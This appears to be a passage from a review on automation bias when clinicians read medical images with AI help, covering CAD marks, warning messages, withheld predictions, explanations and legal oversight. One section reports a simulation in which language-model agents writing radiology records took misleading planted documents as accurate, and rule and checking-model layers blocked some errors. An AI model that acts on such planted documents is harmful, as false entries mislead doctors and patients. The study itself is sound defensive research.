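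However, the always-visible marks had no scores, so part of the benefit may have come from the scores rather than from hiding the marks. Showing scores in both rounds would have separated the two effects.

Kunar's students did worse with marks on request. They asked for them on only 34% of images, and were not clearly more likely to ask when there was a cancer. Kunar points out that 40% of the examinations in Hupse and colleagues' study contained a cancer, compared with 10% of her images, and that people search differently when cancers are rare. The tools also differed, since her students could only ask for marks on the whole image, while the Dutch readers asked about a particular spot they had already noticed.

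The Dutch system shows a mark only where the reader clicks, so it helps readers judge what they have noticed but cannot help with a cancer they overlook. It could also make reinterpretation worse, because a reader who clicks on a faint cancer and gets no mark may take this as an all-clear for that spot. The totals of 73 and 67 do not show how often this happened with cancers the software had missed.

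### Larger marks and written messages

Some computer-aided detection (CAD) systems placed larger marks on areas they rated as more suspicious. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) examined how eight British screening readers responded to these marks. The readers trained for two months on practice sets in which the share of cancers fell from 25% to 5%, so that they would get used to dismissing false marks.

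| Share of women recalled | Small mark | Large mark |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, mark for a mass | 5% | 10% |
| Healthy, mark for calcifications only | 3% | 45% (5 of 11) |
| Cancer, mark for a mass | 71% | 94% |
| Cancer, mark for calcifications only | 79% | 68% |

Readers recalled more women whose images had large marks in every group except the last, where the difference could easily be due to chance. But the software put its large marks on the areas that looked worst, and readers might have recalled the same women if all marks had been the same size. Researchers would have to vary the size at random to find out.

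Readers did not recall 7 of the 24 women whose cancerous mass had a small mark in the right place. These cancers may have been fainter, or readers may have taken a small mark as a sign that the area was probably harmless, much as low scores may have reassured the readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment.

Another design leaves the image unmarked and puts a message beside it. Marks draw the eye automatically and cover some of the tissue, so a message might leave readers freer to search. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) tested this design on 152 students in four experiments. Each student judged 300 images, 30 of which showed a cancer. The software gave a correct warning for 20 of the cancers and a false one for 90 of the 270 healthy images. The wording was either definite ("Cancer Present") or cautious ("Cancer Likely"). In two experiments, a message appeared only when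 the software suspected cancer. In the other two, every image had a message, and images without a warning were labeled "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

Overall, students still missed more cancers without a warning than with one, and raised more false alarms when a warning was false. They missed more cancers when every image had a message. They missed the fewest when a definite warning appeared only for suspected cancers, and this design did not increase false alarms.

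The definite wording also widened the gap in miss rates between cancers with and without a warning, which Patterson and Kunar use as their measure of overreliance. A wide gap can mean that missing warnings do harm, but it can also mean that correct warnings help a lot. The experiments cannot separate these effects because they had no condition without CAD. They also did not test marks on the image, so they cannot show whether messages work better than marks. When the system showed either "Cancer Likely" or no message, students missed more of the cancers that had a warning than of those that had none, a result that remains unexplained.

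The finding about "Cancer Absent" matters most for draft reports. A VLM's draft includes normal findings such as "no pleural effusion", so it resembles a message on every image more than a warning on a few. A draft that listed only abnormal findings and left the radiologist to write the normal ones would be closer to the design with the fewest misses. However, it would save less time, and nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of draft.

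### Withholding doubtful advice

Developers can also suppress advice that is likely to be wrong. The simplest way is to raise the threshold for showing a mark, which removes false marks but leaves more cancers unmarked. For the commercial detector in the earlier break-even calculation, the stricter of the two thresholds would leave 15 more of every 100 cancers without a mark. Readers would have more reason to trust each mark, but they would also see more unmarked cancers, where the missing mark can mislead them.

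A confidence score lets the reader discount doubtful advice without hiding it, but several VLMs assign high confidence even to wrong answers. In Xu and colleagues' skin experiment, wrong answers still misled laypeople who saw a confidence score.

A third approach is selective prediction, in which the system abstains on some questions and tells the user so. Developers have usually evaluated it by simulation. They combine the AI's answers to the questions it would answer with clinicians' unaided answers to the rest, then calculate the overall accuracy. This method assumes that clinicians who are told the AI has abstained will decide exactly as they would without it.

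*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested selective prediction, in which an AI withholds some of its predictions, with 259 clinicians in nine American states. The clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, test results and a history, and decided whether to treat the patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), or any combination of these. Each clinician handled three cases alone and then six with AI. For 125 of them, the AI scored all three diseases in every case. For the other 134, it withheld all its wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed the message "the model defers to you" instead.

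On the decisions where the system flagged its predictions for withholding, clinicians working alone chose the right treatment 62% of the time, compared with 50% when they saw the predictions. Withholding the predictions restored part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who saw the message that a prediction had been withheld left significantly more diseases untreated than clinicians working alone, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in this condition.

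The message evidently influenced people, although it contained no information about the disease. Before starting, clinicians in this group had to tick a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Some may still have taken the lack of a positive prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, as mammogram readers do with a missing mark. The AI's visible predictions for the other two diseases may also have seemed to explain the patient's symptoms well enough.

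Real systems would probably do worse than this one. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so clinicians in the second group saw no wrong ones. A deployed system would have to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it would show clinicians some errors and still cause the undertreatment. The unaided cases always came first, which may also have affected the comparison.

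### Explanations as a safeguard

Readers might reject an AI's wrong answer if they can see the bad reason behind it. Sarah Jabbour, who also led the study of selective prediction, tested this idea in an earlier survey across 13 states. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians received the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 without. The explanations were heat maps laid over the chest X-ray. Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that based its answer on low bone density in patients over 80, which the explanation highlighted.

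*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Patient Safety Learning, 2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points, compared with no AI, when they saw an ordinary model's predictions with explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw a biased model's predictions, and explanations did not significantly reduce this loss. A heat map shows which area of an image influenced the model's prediction, but not how. For the heat map to prevent an error, the clinician has to recognize that the area is irrelevant and reject the prediction for that reason.

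Other results on heat maps are mixed. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction and to 88.5% when a heat map was added, though the further gain could be chance. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that doctors did better when an annotation on the X-ray showed the area behind the advice. Because the advice in that experiment was correct, the result shows that an annotation can help people accept good advice, but not how it affects their response to bad advice.

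Written explanations sway users more than heat maps do. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared the two directly. Eighty-five doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists, each judged 80 chest X-rays. A small VLM suggested one finding per image and was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 suggestions without an explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

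Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the four formats (no explanation, a heat map, a written explanation, or both) when averaged over right and wrong suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, participants with only the written explanation were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with only the heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Yet participants liked the written explanations best and thought the model with heat maps was less accurate, although the underlying model was the same. Each X-ray took 36.0 seconds without an explanation, 39.6 with a heat map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both.

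On this evidence, adding a heat map to the text takes almost no extra time and removes much of the harm. The map may help because people can compare it with the text. If the text describes fluid at the base of the left lung but the map highlights the right shoulder, at least one of them must be wrong.

### Step-by-step reasoning and lists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about text explanations. Philipp Spitzer and colleagues asked the 101 American radiologists to type a diagnosis, instead of choosing from options, for each of 20 difficult CT and MRI cases from a medical journal's picture quiz. One group worked without AI. The others saw either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or its step-by-step reasoning towards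 a single diagnosis.

| What radiologists saw | AI's own accuracy | Gain over radiologists without AI | Gave the AI's diagnosis when it was right | Gave the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

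The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations. For the list, the last two columns count only its first diagnosis.

In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning followed its wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. They followed correct diagnoses slightly more often, and they also received more of them, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helps radiologists notice the AI's mistakes is stronger than these figures support.

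Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for the correctness of the AI's diagnosis and explanation. The advantage disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong: radiologists shown the reasoning were right 94.0% of the time, and those shown the list 95.8%. The researchers object that this comparison leaves out the cases where the AI's help made the most difference. Each group also had only 23 to 30 radiologists, so differences in skill between the groups could have affected the results.

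The poor result for the list is more surprising, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid fixing on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so the reader stops thinking of others. This could matter for the studies described earlier in which a model ranked diagnoses for residents.

In the Seoul study, by contrast, better rationales made readers more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Xu and colleagues found the same danger with written explanations for laypeople, as did Kayser and colleagues with non-specialist doctors. These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because Spitzer and colleagues compared formats, while the Seoul researchers compared better and worse rationales within one format. Reasoning can therefore be a better format than a list, even though good reasoning makes a wrong answer more persuasive.

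The effect of an explanation also depends on whether it contains errors when the answer is wrong. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, every wrong diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning came with a faulty explanation, so radiologists had a mistake to find. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the written explanations rarely invented a warning sign, so laypeople had fewer errors to notice. Kayser and colleagues had radiologists rate the factual accuracy of every explanation, and found that participants did worst when a wrong suggestion came with a largely accurate explanation. They were then about 10 percentage points more likely to agree with the suggestion than when it came with no explanation.

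Showing a model's step-by-step reasoning can reduce overreliance only if the reader can spot a faulty step. A radiologist may know that a described feature does not fit the diagnosis, but a medical student or a patient probably will not. An interface that suits radiologists could therefore be a bad choice for the doctors who order the scans. Nobody has tested step-by-step reasoning on both groups with the same images.

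### Checks on draft reports

There is much less evidence on interfaces for draft reports. One proposal is to link each sentence of the draft to a region of the image, so that clicking on "nodule in the left lower lobe" highlights the nodule. The combination of text and heat maps in Kayser and colleagues' experiment is the closest thing to a test of this, and its result is encouraging. But general-purpose models scored very poorly in *ABRA* at marking findings they had to locate themselves, so many links could highlight the wrong region. Links also don't help readers notice a finding that the draft omits, because there is no sentence to click on.

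Another proposal addresses that gap by requiring the radiologist to look again and tick the most important negative statements, such as "no pneumothorax", before signing. This resembles cognitive forcing, but it happens after the draft has shaped the radiologist's first impression. The tick could also become automatic. At the rate in the Seoul emergency department study, a radiologist would correctly tick "no pneumothorax" about 52 times for every case that had one. The clinicians who ticked a box about what it meant when the AI reported nothing went on to undertreat their patients, which is a reason not to rely on this kind of confirmation.

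Software can also check the text before it enters the record. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested such checks on six current models that wrote summaries of who had been told about a finding, notes for cancer conferences, and updates on recommended follow-up scans. The 48 invented cases contained only text, and 43 of them had a second version with a misleading document, such as a letter that named the wrong side of the body.

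A first layer of fixed rules checked, for example, whether a cited report existed and belonged to the right examination. A second layer was another language model, which compared each statement with its sources. The first column counts attempts that ended with at least one serious error in the record:

| Safeguards | Attempts with a serious error | Entries and other actions blocked | Blocks that were justified |
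|---|---|---|---|
| Access permissions only | 19.4% | none | not applicable |
| Fixed rules | 16.7% | 196 | 36% |
| Fixed rules and a checking model | 13.2% | 595 | 32% |

Both layers together removed about a third of the serious errors. The drop with rules alone could be due to chance. In one case, a scan had revealed an unexpected clot in the lung, and nobody had told the patient's doctors. The model's summary included a statement that a finding from a different examination had been communicated, which could have led readers to think the doctors already knew about the clot. A rule blocked the statement because it cited the other examination's report.

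The checks worked less well against plausible but false information. When the records included a misleading document, 17.4% of attempts still ended in a serious error with both layers in place. The models had usually opened the document and treated it as accurate. A larger checking model, tried with two of the six models, did not reduce errors further.

With both layers, the software blocked slightly more than one action per attempt on average, and two in three of those blocks were unnecessary. The models revised their entries and continued, so the false alarms did not measurably reduce the number of tasks they completed. A radiologist who had to deal with each false alarm might start dismissing them, as readers did with CAD's false marks. The simulation by Eminovic and colleagues had no human readers, so it cannot show whether people would read a draft less carefully if they knew software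 had already checked it. It also had no images, so it cannot show whether such checks would catch a missed nodule.

### Responsibility and the law

A hospital can also tell image readers, without changing the interface, that they will have to answer for their decisions. Most of the evidence for this comes from aviation research. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that students made fewer omission and commission errors in a simulated flight task if they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In an experiment by Mosier and colleagues, telling professional pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect. The pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but they may also have been more careful in other ways.

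In radiology, accountability could even increase reliance on AI. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?* (2023), Bernstein and colleagues had a small group of radiologists look for lung cancer on chest X-rays. When the AI was wrong, they made fewer errors if they believed its output would be deleted than if they believed it would stay in the patient's file. Following the AI can feel safer when its output is kept, because a radiologist who wrongly overrules it leaves a record that a lawyer could use later.

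Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. Diagnostic imaging software generally counts as high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale. The requirement did not yet apply to such software in December 2026. The 2024 text of the Act set 2 August 2027 as the start date, and the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone it to 2 August 2028.

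The article may not apply when a patient uploads a scan to a general-purpose chatbot. A company can argue that a product not intended for diagnosis is not a medical device, even if people use it as one.

Warnings do not always prevent overreliance. Skitka's students knew that their aid could fail, and Kunar's participants knew that some cancers would not be marked, yet both groups made the errors that the warnings were meant to prevent. Article 14 aims for awareness but does not prescribe a particular interface or limit how many errors users may accept. Regulators who want stronger evidence could ask manufacturers to test readers on images that the software gets wrong, with and without its output, and to publish the difference in performance.
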